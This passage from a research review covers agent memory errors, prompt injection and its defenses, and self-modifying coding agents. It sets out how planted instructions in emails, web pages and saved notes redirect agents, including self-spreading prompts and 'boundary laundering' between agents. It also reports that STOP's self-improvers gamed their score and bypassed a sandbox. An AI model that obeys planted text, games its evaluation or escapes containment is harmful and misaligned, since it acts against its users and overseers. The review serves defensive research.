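ACE improved results by an average of 10.6% over strong alternatives on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones. It also worked without correct answers to learn from, as long as the agent received the results of running its code. The counters are less reliable than the merging step because the model decides which items helped. A false item can accumulate favorable marks, as Eurisko's H59 did credit, and the merging software would not detect it.

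### Self-checks and outside checks

Most agents with a memory look up a few past tasks that resemble the new one and use them as examples. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the more similar the new task was to a stored one, the more similar the agent's output was to the stored output. This helps if the stored output is correct, but if it is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error, store the result and retrieve it later as another example.

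The researchers tested three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini as the model. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. Each began with 100 or 180 stored examples, and they compared four rules for adding new ones.

| Rule for storing new work | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
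| Store everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Store what a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Store what matches the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything did worse than storing nothing in all three cases, though only negligibly for network attacks. Checking each result against the known answer, a stand-in for human review, did best in all three. Relying on the model's own approval had mixed results.

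The sizes of the memories help explain why. With the language model as judge, the hospital agent stored about 1,780 new records. It answered about 750 of its 2,392 questions correctly, so at least 1,000 of the stored records must have been wrong. Even so, its accuracy was nearly twice that of the agent that stored nothing new. The driving agent stored about 980 records, of which at least 240 were failures, and this was enough to make it perform worse than the agent with a fixed memory.

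A weak check can therefore help one agent and harm another. The fixed memory contained only correct examples, which already worked fairly well for the driving agent, so only good new records were worth adding. The hospital agent did so badly with its 100 original examples that even a collection that mixed good and bad records improved it. This is an inference from the totals, since the experiment did not vary the quality of the judge separately.

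The snowballing study showed that models can recognise many of their own errors when they examine a claim separately. Xiong's results show that this ability is not enough for a model to reliably choose what to keep in its own memory. Outside information can help even without a full set of correct answers. ACE benefited from the results of running code, which the model could not change by writing a more convincing explanation.

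Deleting records is a second defence. Xiong and colleagues removed records that agents seldom retrieved and records that had led to poor results when used as examples. Together with selective storage, this raised performance by an average of 10 percentage points over simply letting the memory grow. A faulty measure of results, however, would cause agents to delete the wrong records.

### Errors that return after deletion

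Agents often store both records of their work and rules they infer from it. Suppose a household agent finds a mug after searching every cupboard and writes the rule "search the cupboards first". It follows the rule on the next ten tasks and stores a record of each. Someone then notices that the rule wastes time and deletes it. When the agent next looks for lessons in its records, it finds ten tasks in which it searched the cupboards first, some of them successful, and writes the same rule again.

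Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. Deleting the rule is not enough, because the error returns through the evidence it helped to create. Doyle's truth maintenance system would have dropped a conclusion whose only support led back to itself, but an agent's memory usually doesn't record these dependencies. For their analysis, Wang and colleagues attach to each record a list of the stored rules that were in the agent's context at the time, and they keep the list even after those rules are gone. A maintainer can use such a list to decide where to look for a rule's influence, but the list cannot show that the rule influenced what the agent did.

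Their own design, Anti-Persistence, keeps records of tasks and outcomes but no inferred rules. Before each task, a selector either passes records of similar tasks straight to the agent or has the model turn them into action patterns, a plan or warnings drawn from failures. It chooses based on which of these options worked on similar tasks, with a small penalty for extra model calls. The system discards this guidance after the task.

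The researchers tested three language models on three benchmarks that simulate household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. Each agent went through ten rounds of practice and then attempted tasks it had not practiced. The table gives the average over all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

| What the agent kept between tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ReAct, a standard agent loop) | 40.6% |
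| Inferred rules | 49.0% |
| Records and inferred rules | 49.3% |
| Records | 53.5% |
| Records, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |

The paper's title overstates its results. Agents that stored only inferred rules beat ReAct in all nine combinations, but storing raw records generally helped more, and adding rules to the records usually reduced the benefit.

In a more direct test, agents received the same kinds of guidance and differed only in whether they stored it afterward. On household tasks, agents using Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when they discarded the guidance and 26.7% when they stored it, slightly below ReAct's 29.3%. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model on these tasks, the success rates were 96.0% and 92.7%. Agents that discarded the guidance also did better on online shopping with both models, by 12.3 and 6.7 points.

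These results show that storing guidance did harm in these settings, but they do not prove that error reproduction caused it. Stored rules also take up context space that useful records could use, and a rule that suits one task can mislead an agent on another without producing a new rule. The evidence for reproduction consists of associations between older and newer rules. The researchers labeled rules as biased based on the success of the tasks that followed, so a sound rule could be labeled biased if agents happened to use it on difficult tasks. They acknowledge that their analysis does not show that decline is inevitable or that every method of maintaining stored rules fails. Even with Anti-Persistence, temporary guidance can shape a record and influence the agent again through that record.

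ACE stores inferred rules permanently and reports large gains, which seems to contradict this, but the two papers made different comparisons. Zhang and colleagues compared itemized notes with other ways of building a context, using DeepSeek-V3.1, a 671-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues compared stored guidance with temporary guidance, and their main comparison did not include ACE. In their tests, stored rules hurt the weaker model most. A model that writes better rules, or ignores bad ones more readily, may be able to keep them safely, but neither paper tested this directly.

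### A proof that self-fed agents grow without limit

Ability, like errors, may build up in an agent's context. *When Your Own Output Becomes Your Training Data* (Ando, 2025) offers a proof that an agent that feeds its output back as input grows in complexity without limit once it passes a certain threshold. Despite the title, the model concerns an agent's context and involves no training.

Let C(t) be the size of the context after t passes, and let Ω measure the information in each new output. The proof rests on two assumptions about a threshold Γ and a fixed positive number δ:

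1. Whenever the context is larger than Γ, the next output contains more than Γ units of information.
2. Each pass increases the context by at least δ × Ω.

Every pass beyond the threshold therefore adds at least δ × Γ to the context. After k more passes, the total added is at least k × δ × Γ, which grows without limit as k increases. For example, with Γ = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, each pass adds at least 10 units.

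The proof is short because its assumptions nearly guarantee the conclusion. They require every output to add at least a fixed amount and never allow the system to lose anything. A quantity that always increases by at least 10 will eventually exceed any limit. But if each addition were half the previous one, starting at 100, the total would never exceed 200. The proof leaves open the difficult question of whether a real agent meets these assumptions.

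Real language models also break the second assumption because their context has a maximum length. With room for 200,000 units, the agent in the example would fill its context within 19,900 passes of crossing the threshold, and would then have to discard something whenever it added more. Ando acknowledges this limit. He includes a result that a finite context keeps the size bounded, and he describes the theorem as applying to the limit of an infinite window.

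A separate theorem states that such a loop never settles on a fixed state as long as its output contains some randomness. However, a loop can keep changing without growing. In Ando's example, the system overwrites a one-bit memory with a random 0 or 1 on every pass, so the memory never settles but also never holds more than one bit. He presents a short program as a numerical check of the growth theorem, but its stored value is also always 0 or 1, so it never reaches the threshold of 10.

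One of the measures of information that Ando suggests is compression gain, the number of bits that a compression program saves. Repetitive text compresses best, so a model stuck on one sentence would score higher than one that wrote varied text of the same length. Ando also claims that the program shortens every non-empty string by at least one bit. No lossless method can do this, because there are fewer short strings than long ones, so two different strings would have to share a compressed form.

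Ando fed the output of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, back into its context ten times. With random sampling, the context grew by about 22 tokens per pass, reaching 218. When the software always chose the most likely token, the context stopped growing at 9 tokens. Ando did not test whether the model became better at anything, and a growing token count does not show that it did.

If an agent only adds to its context, its use of computing resources can still grow out of control. In the standard design of a language model, doubling the length of the context roughly quadruples one large part of the computation. Ando suggests limiting the context's length, compressing it with some loss, or having an outside check reject the agent's prompts once the agent exceeds a budget.

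Xiong's hospital agent was more accurate with a smaller, filtered memory than with a larger, unfiltered one. When it stored everything, its memory grew from 100 records to 2,411 and it answered 13.0% of questions correctly, fewer than with the original 100. When it stored only work that matched the correct answer, it ended with 1,012 records and answered 38.9% correctly.

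## Instructions and data in one stream of text, 2022–2026

An agent's context holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, web pages and emails the agent has fetched, and everything the model has written so far. The software running the model joins all this text into one sequence of tokens, and the same weights process every token. A processor can block execution of a memory page marked as data, whatever the page contains, but a language model has no equivalent mechanism.

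Developers divide this sequence with role markers, special tokens that show where each message begins and who or what supplied it. The markers distinguish the developer's system message, the user's messages, the model's own words, and tool outputs, which come from something the agent looked up or ran. The markers are part of the same sequence as the text they label. Training makes a model more likely to follow text marked as the user's than text marked as a tool's output, but the model can still follow either.

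In September 2022, the programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" for attacks in which a model follows instructions in text it should only have read. At first, people worried about users who typed such text themselves. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker does not need access to the conversation, but can put instructions in a web page or email that someone else's assistant will later retrieve. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on mock applications built with GPT-4. In most cases, the planted text stayed in the context and so influenced the model for the rest of the session.

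The same confusion can arise without an attacker. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated email program that uses a version of Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. The model was instructed to summarize the user's emails and never to act on requests inside them. When an email about a team-building event asked the recipient to reply with a confirmation, the model issued the command to send one. A survey by Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), *LLM agents security duality*, calls the general failure to separate instructions from content "instruction boundary collapse".

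### What role markers do inside a model

According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), models learn the meaning of role markers in two ways. Providers deliberately train them to give some roles priority over others. Models also learn from the rest of their training data, much of which consists of conversations with marked roles, including logs from earlier models. In these conversations the model almost always obeys the system message, so each generation learns to obey it partly from the example of earlier ones. As a result, if software puts the wrong marker on a piece of text, the model gives that text more influence than it should have.

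*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that correct markers are often not enough either. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning.

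The classifier gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being the model's reasoning when the markers were correct, 83% when there were no markers, and 85% when the researchers marked the whole conversation as the user's. The model's internal activity reflected how the text sounded far more than how it was labeled. In four models, real users' messages still received a 76% to 88% probability of being user text after the researchers marked them as tool output.

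This perception also predicted whether an agent would obey a command hidden in a web page. In 1,000 trials, the researchers kept the command the same and varied the wording around it. The agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group of trials where the classifier rated the command least like user text, and 70% in the group where it rated the command most like user text. The wording could also have affected obedience in some other way, and the four models had only 20 to 120 billion parameters. But the result suggests why a model has trouble disregarding data that resembles an instruction. Text in the right style can also pass for the model's own earlier thinking.

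### Measuring separation

Zverev and colleagues proposed the first formal measure of how well a model separates instructions from data. A model g receives a task s in a place reserved for instructions and a text d in a place reserved for data. The test adds a short, unrelated instruction x, called a probe, to one place or the other:

separation = average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

D measures how much the model's outputs differ between the two cases. If the score is zero, the position of the probe makes no difference, and the model treats data as instructions. A model that follows the probe only when it appears among the instructions gets a high score.

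Nobody can list every possible output of a language model, so the practical version looks for one telltale word. In one example, the task is to judge whether a text is positive or negative, and the probe is the question of what a group of crows is called. The word "murder" will almost certainly appear if the model answers the probe, and almost certainly won't if it only judges the text. Suppose the word appears in 80 of 100 trials when the probe is among the instructions, and in 60 of those 80 it also appears when the probe is in the data. The separation score is the share of the 80 in which the word appears only when the probe is among the instructions, which is 20/80, or 25%. A second score, utility, is the share of all probes that the model answers when they are among the instructions, here 80%.

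The researchers built a set of 9,160 such tests, called SEP, and tried three remedies: the best of several prompts explaining the distinction, a string of extra tokens chosen by an optimization program, and further training of the weights.

| Model and remedy | Separation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Seven open models, no remedy | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Seven open models, best explanation | 52.6% | 62.3% |
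| Seven open models, optimized tokens | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Seven open models, further training | 95.5% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4, no remedy | 20.8% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4, best explanation | 95.3% | 96.6% |

Further training was the most reliable way to separate instructions from data in the open models, but the models also stopped answering many probes they should have answered. Meta's Llama-2 reached 93.3% separation while its utility fell from 83.3% to 16.5%. The separation score counts only probes that a model answers when they are in the right place, so a model that ignores most instructions can still score well.

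GPT-4's result of 95.3% looks much better, but GPT-4 had helped write the tests, which may have given it an advantage. It still followed roughly 400 probes that it should have treated as data. Without a remedy, larger models generally did no better than smaller ones. Zverev and colleagues suggest that a more capable model can more easily do both the task and the probe.

Newer models still have this problem. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) ran the SEP tests on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model released in 2026, using six standard ways of inserting the extra instruction. At least one of the six worked in 99.4% of cases. This test is harsher than the original because the model fails if any of the six works, but the result leaves little doubt that the untreated model mixes instructions and data.

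### Planted text that returns

An injection normally ends with the session, when the software clears the context. It can last longer if the model writes the planted text somewhere a later session will read.

Greshake and colleagues gave a chat program based on GPT-4 a simple long-term memory. A planted instruction led the model to save part of that instruction as a note. After the researchers reset the program, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the notes from the last conversation, when it followed the planted text again. The text harmlessly made the model talk like a pirate, but the same method would work with other instructions.

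Here an attacker writes the bad rule and the model stores it, whereas in the loop described earlier for agents with memories, the model inferred the rule from its own records. Storage makes even unreliable attacks worthwhile because the model has many chances to read the rule. If the model has a 5% chance of reading it in any session, it has a 92% chance of reading it at least once in 50 sessions. If the model can write the rule to a settings file that the software loads every time, it will read the rule in every session.

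The text can also return through messages. In another of Greshake's demonstrations, an email assistant read a planted instruction, looked up the user's contacts and sent them the instruction, which other assistants might then read. In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi developed this idea with a self-replicating prompt for email assistants, which they called Morris II after a worm that spread across the internet in 1988. Greshake's demonstrations used mock applications and prepared content, and the paper reports examples rather than success rates, so it does not show how far such text would spread in practice.

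The spread depends on how many assistants receive the text from each affected assistant and what share of them obey it. Suppose each affected assistant sends the text to 20 others and 6% of them obey. Each round then affects 20 × 0.06 = 1.2 times as many assistants as the last. This factor plays the same part as g in the error equation. Because it is above 1, the outbreak grows until few new assistants remain to receive the text. If a filter reduces the share that obeys from 6% to 4%, the factor falls to 0.8, and the outbreak dies out after affecting an average of five assistants, including the first.

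An imperfect defense can therefore stop a self-replicating prompt from spreading. It gives much less protection to a person an attacker has targeted, because the attacker can keep trying and may need to succeed only once.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

The most direct remedy is to train models to use role markers to decide how much authority an instruction has. *The Instruction Hierarchy*, by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), ranks system messages highest, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs, and tool outputs. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones, and ignore it or refuse if it conflicts with them. For example, a car-sales assistant should grant a user's request to switch to Spanish but not a request to buy a car for a dollar.

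The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example:

- For instructions that fit together, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts and put the parts at different ranks. They trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the top.
- For instructions that conflict, they trained the model to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

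The researchers rewarded a second model for fooling the first with instructions written to be hidden in web pages. Training improved resistance to attack by up to 63%, and by up to 34% for kinds of attack it had left out. Explaining the ranking in the system message, without the training, worked much less well. The main drawback was that the trained model refused more harmless requests on two sets of tests, both of which the researchers had designed to provoke that mistake. They expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

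They also simplified the problem by treating every instruction in a web page or tool output as illegitimate. This rule is safe for summarizing a news article, but it works poorly when a user asks an agent to follow an installation guide.

The rank of a model's own outputs matters for feedback loops. When a model summarizes a web page, the page has the lowest rank, but the summary ranks higher because the model wrote it. Rank depends on who wrote the text, regardless of its sources, so an instruction carried over from the page into the summary gains a higher rank.

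StruQ, which Sizhe Chen and colleagues proposed in the same year, is simpler. It trains a model to follow only the instructions inside a block marked by special tokens. This suits a program that performs one task on other people's text. Wallace and colleagues objected that a general assistant would be much less useful if it never followed lower-ranked text, because its users reasonably add to the developer's instructions. Later work has added more ranks. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five, and treats violations of higher-ranked instructions as more serious.

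### A mark on every token

Role markers appear at the start and end of a message, so they have to influence how the model treats every token in between. *ASIDE* (2025) instead encodes the distinction between instructions and data in each token. A network represents a token as a list of numbers called an embedding, which is normally the same whether the token appears in an instruction or in data. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data tokens by a quarter turn. For example, if two of the numbers for a token are 3 and 1 in an instruction, they become −1 and 3 in data.

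Ordinary software applies the rotation based on where the text came from, so an attacker who controls only the words cannot undo it, even if the words sound like a user's. Developers still have to train the model with the rotation in place so that it learns what the rotation means.

ASIDE measured the results with the SEP tests and with AlpacaEval, in which another language model compares the quality of answers. It reports much better separation without a loss of utility, which would avoid the trade-off that Zverev and colleagues found with further training. However, the rotation only signals which tokens are data. It does not prevent the model from following instructions in them, because learned weights still determine how the model processes those tokens.

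### Planning without reading the data

In 2025, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL, a system that separates instructions from data outside the model. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models, only one of which reads untrusted text.

1. A planning model sees the user's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short Python program that fixes which tools to use and in what order.
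2. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other outside text. It can summarize them or extract a date, but it has no tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It attaches a label to every value, showing where the value came from and who may see it, and checks these labels against a policy before each use of a tool.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to send meeting notes to the address in Ana's email. An instruction planted in the email cannot add another step, because the planning model has already written the program without seeing the email. That instruction could still lead the quarantined model to return the wrong address. The interpreter labels the address as coming from outside, so a policy can block the message or ask the user to confirm it.

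*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL prevented nearly all the attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, while completing about as many tasks as other systems. In CaMeL, outside text can determine which of the planned branches the program takes, but it cannot introduce a new one. This makes requests such as "do whatever my manager's email asks" awkward, because they give the planning model almost no information to plan with.

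The protection can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL. The first coordinated the others, the second searched a database of job applicants, and the third sent messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague, Julie. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to send the summary to an outside address as well.

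The first two agents correctly treated the database text as untrusted, and neither changed its plan. But the coordinator then put the summary into a request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planning model read the planted instruction and added a step to email the outside address. The researchers call this boundary laundering.

They also proved that, under a mild assumption about what agents can ask of one another, any such system with more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted text fails their strict definition of security, even if each agent meets it on its own. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside values through separate channels, so the receiving agent's planning model never reads the values.

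On a version of AgentDojo for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The researchers could still construct an attack that separate CaMeLs did not stop. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks than the less secure systems, but the drop was modest with the strongest models.

### Following a note into the next session

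A single assistant can make the same mistake between sessions that Peters-Gill's agents made with one another. For example, a user might ask, "Summarize today's email from the print shop and save a note about it." The email contains an invoice number, a delivery date, and a request that the assistant send copies of future invoices to another address.

CaMeL's planning model writes a program with three steps: fetch the email, have the quarantined model summarize it, and save the summary. The interpreter labels the email as outside text. The quarantined model includes the email's sentence about copies in its summary, which inherits the label because it comes from the email. The program has no step for sending copies, so it sends none, but it does save the summary with that sentence in it.

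A week later, the user asks the assistant to pay the print shop's invoice using the saved notes. The outcome depends on whether the label was stored with the text.

| What storage kept | What the planning model sees | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Text and label | The name of a value it cannot read | The quarantined model extracts the invoice number, and the sentence about copies cannot add a step |
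| Text only, which the software loads as the user's notes | The full note, as trusted text | The planning model may add a step that sends a copy of the invoice |

In the second case, the first session was completely secure, but the second session's plan still includes the attacker's instruction. The note looks more trustworthy than the email did because the assistant wrote it.

Training a model to rank its instructions does not solve this either. The summary is the model's own output, so it already ranks above the email it came from. To make an assistant's memory reliable, its designer might have the software add saved notes to the system message at the start of each session. The sentence would then have the highest rank, even if its wording had not changed, and the model would be right to follow it under the rules it learned.

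The label prevents this only if the model cannot edit or omit it, so ordinary software must store it in a protected layer. Doyle's truth maintenance system kept a justification with each belief for a similar reason. A CaMeL label does not show whether a statement is true. If the email gives a false invoice number, the note will contain a correctly labeled false number, and the user or an outside check must catch it.

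Labels also spread when the assistant combines notes. If one in ten notes contains outside text and the assistant combines ten random notes into a weekly summary, there is only a 35% chance that none of the ten contains outside text. Otherwise, the summary inherits the outside label, and the planning model cannot read it. After a year of summaries of summaries, the planning model might be unable to read most of what the assistant has stored. A designer can let users clear a label after reviewing a note, but this protects them only as long as they read what they approve.

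### Tests against attackers who adapt

A defense that stops a fixed list of attacks may fail against someone who has studied it. Ye and colleagues write that human testers and adaptive attacks have reached success rates near 100% against models with almost perfect benchmark scores. They argue that such models have mostly memorized familiar attacks and do not recognize where text came from.

Peng and colleagues tested this by comparing fixed attacks with PISmith, a method that trains a separate attacking model against each defense. The attacker had ten attempts at each of 1,024 SEP tests, and one success was enough. All four rows of the table use Qwen3.6-27B. Meta-SecAlign, whose lead author also led the work on StruQ, trains a model to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones. GRPO gives each of the model's answers a single score based on whether it followed the planted instruction. SecOPD is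 Peng and colleagues' own method.

| Training | Fixed attacks, SEP | PISmith, SEP | Fixed attacks, AgentDojo | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 97.9% | 26.7% | 88.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% | 5.5% | 88.5% |
| GRPO | 15.0% | 61.2% | 0.7% | 83.1% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | 4.7% | 88.1% |

On fixed attacks alone, Meta-SecAlign appears to have removed most of the problem. Against PISmith it was hardly better than no training.

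SecOPD differs from the other methods because it scores each token separately. A model often answers the user's question and then also obeys the planted instruction, so a single score for the whole answer mixes good and bad. In SecOPD, the model answers a question whose data contain a planted instruction. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the same question without the planted instruction and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer:

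feedback = log(copy's probability) − log(model's probability)

If the model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the copy gives it 0.6, the feedback is +0.18, and training slightly encourages the token. If the copy gives it 0.01, because nothing in the clean question makes it likely, the feedback is −3.9, and training strongly discourages the token. The copy doesn't need to detect attacks, because its input never contains one.

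In one test, the user asked for an explanation of biodiversity and the data contained an instruction to add a sentence about the seasons. The models trained with Meta-SecAlign and GRPO explained biodiversity and then added the sentence. The SecOPD model gave only the explanation.

Peng and colleagues see this as evidence against the view that developers cannot rely on a model to be secure. It does weaken Zverev's finding that better separation greatly reduces utility, since SecOPD's average utility was the same as the untreated model's. But the researchers trained only one model and say that stronger future attacks may break it. SecOPD also scored worse than GRPO on AgentDojo, where no attacker adapted to either method.

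AgentDojo's scores can overstate how much a defense reduces an agent's ability to complete tasks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that some of the benchmark's planted instructions overwrite information that the agent needs. In one task, the agent has to pay a bill, but the attack has replaced the details of the bill, so an agent that correctly ignores the attack still cannot finish the task.

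### Whether the boundary can hold

Researchers disagree about how much of this protection a model can learn. Peng's results are the strongest evidence that a model can learn much of it. Ye's results suggest a reason for doubt, because the models tested identified a text's source mainly by its style, which an attacker can imitate. Researchers could use Ye's classifier to test whether methods such as SecOPD change how a model identifies the source or only suppress the resulting behavior.

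SecOPD also assumes that the trusted parts of the input have already been identified. It cannot protect an agent that has to work this out from context, such as one reading a note that has lost its label. Even a perfectly trained model would follow the print shop's sentence if the software presented it as the developer's.

CaMeL does not depend on the model's judgment in this way, but it limits what an agent can do with what it reads. Zverev and colleagues expected a solution to require fundamentally new approaches, perhaps in model architecture. ASIDE is one such attempt, though the model must still be trained to use the mark ASIDE adds.

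In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating prompt injection like SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs commands hidden in a user's input. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely because databases can accept commands and values separately. The Centre said that prompt injection may never have an equivalent solution and advised developers to limit the damage a successful attack could do. That month, OpenAI also said that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved, though it continued to train the agent in its web browser against new attacks.

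In 2026, model providers train their models to respect roles but don't claim that this is sufficient. Peng and colleagues recommend the same caution for models that use their method, and advise developers to filter inputs, restrict and monitor agents' actions, and give agents no more access than they need. The remaining failure rates justify this caution. If an attack has a 4.7% chance of success and an attacker can make 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 62%. The consequences of a successful attack depend on what the agent has permission to do, including whether it can write to its own memory.

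## Agents that rewrite their own code, 2023–2026

An agent that can write to its own memory can change what it will read later. If it can also write to the files that run it, it can change its tools, standing instructions and the order in which it works. Since 2023, researchers have built agents whose assigned task is to make such changes. These systems evaluate a new version by its benchmark score, whereas a Gödel machine would have required a proof that the new version was better.

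*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) describes an agent as a language model joined to a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Most self-modifying agents edit only the scaffold. An edit might add a checklist to the standing instructions, let a tool replace one line of a file instead of the whole file, or make the program try a task three times and choose the best attempt. The model's weights, the benchmark, the scoring program and the rule for choosing which version to build on usually stay fixed.

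### An improver applied to itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a function that scores it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is also a piece of code, so it can work on itself:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here Iₜ is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, and û scores an improver by the average quality of the solutions it produces on practice tasks. In each round, the current improver takes its own code as input and tries to improve it, and the output becomes the next improver.

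The main practice task was to work out whether a hidden selection from ten bits contains an odd number of ones, using examples that sometimes give the wrong answer. With GPT-4, average performance on new examples rose over the first three rounds. GPT-4 wrote improvers that used known search methods such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing. One improver produced after four rounds also beat the original on five other tasks, by 1.5 to 54 percentage points. The same loop made performance worse with GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral.

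Progress was uneven even with GPT-4, partly because a program good at improving solutions to the practice task may not be good at improving itself. The researchers first wrote the budget for running time and model calls into the improver's prompt, but later versions tended to drop those instructions and tried to game the score. The researchers then moved the budget into the description of the scoring function, outside the code that the loop rewrote. Some of the generated code also bypassed a sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it.

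### One generation of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine reduces the mismatch between the practice task and self-improvement by using programming for both. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) began with one simple agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. The system tried to produce one new agent in each of 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of faults in real software projects. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) reconstructs the details of a round from the public logs.

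1. **Run the benchmark.** Every agent in the archive has attempted some of the tasks, and the software has stored its score and a log of each attempt.
2. **Choose a parent.** An agent with score s and c children gets the weight σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children gets 0.5. With four children it would get 0.1, and a childless agent that solves 20% gets about 0.05.
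3. **Choose a failure.** The software usually picks one of the parent's failed tasks at random. Otherwise it assigns a goal that the researchers wrote, such as reducing the number of empty answers.
4. **Diagnose and propose.** OpenAI's model o1 reads the log of the failed task, including the results of tests hidden from the agent. It then proposes an improvement, under instructions not to make it specific to that task.
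5. **Implement.** The parent receives the proposal as a programming task and edits a copy of its own code. It does not see the failure that prompted the proposal.
6. **Score.** The child attempts 10 tasks, then 50 more if it does well enough. If it solves more than 40% of the 60 and ranks in the archive's top two, it attempts another 140.
7. **Archive.** The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

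Early on, three different failures led o1 to propose that the file-editing tool change a range of lines instead of overwriting the whole file. One agent added the ability to edit single lines and words, with a check that rejected any change that left the file less than 30% similar to the original. Another added a command that replaces one exact passage with another and fails if the passage is missing or appears more than once. Many later agents descended from the second one.

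The first agent solved 20% of the SWE-bench tasks, and the best agent solved 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the Polyglot tasks, while Claude edited the agents.

A score of 50% on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and picking the highest of many noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is, so tests outside the original run are more convincing. The best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, although it was not developed on that benchmark. When the researchers replaced its model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, while the first agent solved 19.0% with the same model. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

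### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, which also uses a single agent to solve programming tasks and edit its own code. Its score rose from 17% to 53% on a selection of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Zhang and colleagues call this approach hill climbing because it pursues immediate gains in the score. Their own archive lets weaker agents have descendants too. The ancestors of their best SWE-bench agent include two that scored lower than their parents.

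In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the diagnosis in step 4 follows a procedure that people wrote and the agent cannot change. This works for programming, where a better agent is probably also better at editing code, but an agent that learned to write better poetry would not get better at editing its own code as a result. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agent change this procedure too. A hyperagent is a single program with a part that performs tasks and a part that edits the whole program, including the editing part. The rule for choosing parents and the scoring procedure stayed fixed in the main experiments.

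Hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on Polyglot with the same model settings as before, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. They also learned to predict whether conferences had accepted AI papers, reaching 71% accuracy, compared with 63% for an earlier hand-built reviewer. Their starting score on this task was zero only because the first agent did not give its answers in the required format, so part of the improvement came from learning to use that format.

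The researchers then tested whether the editing part had learned anything general. They took hyperagents developed on paper review and robot training, kept the editing part fixed, and gave each one 50 rounds to build an agent that grades solutions to difficult math problems.

| What the researchers carried over | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| The task-performing part | 10 points |
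| The editing part | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

The editing part clearly carried over something useful, but the grading agents initially scored zero because of their answer format, so the test partly measured how quickly an editor could find and fix that problem. The advantage was much smaller over a longer run in which the editing part could keep changing. After 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 64% and those that started from scratch reached 61%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

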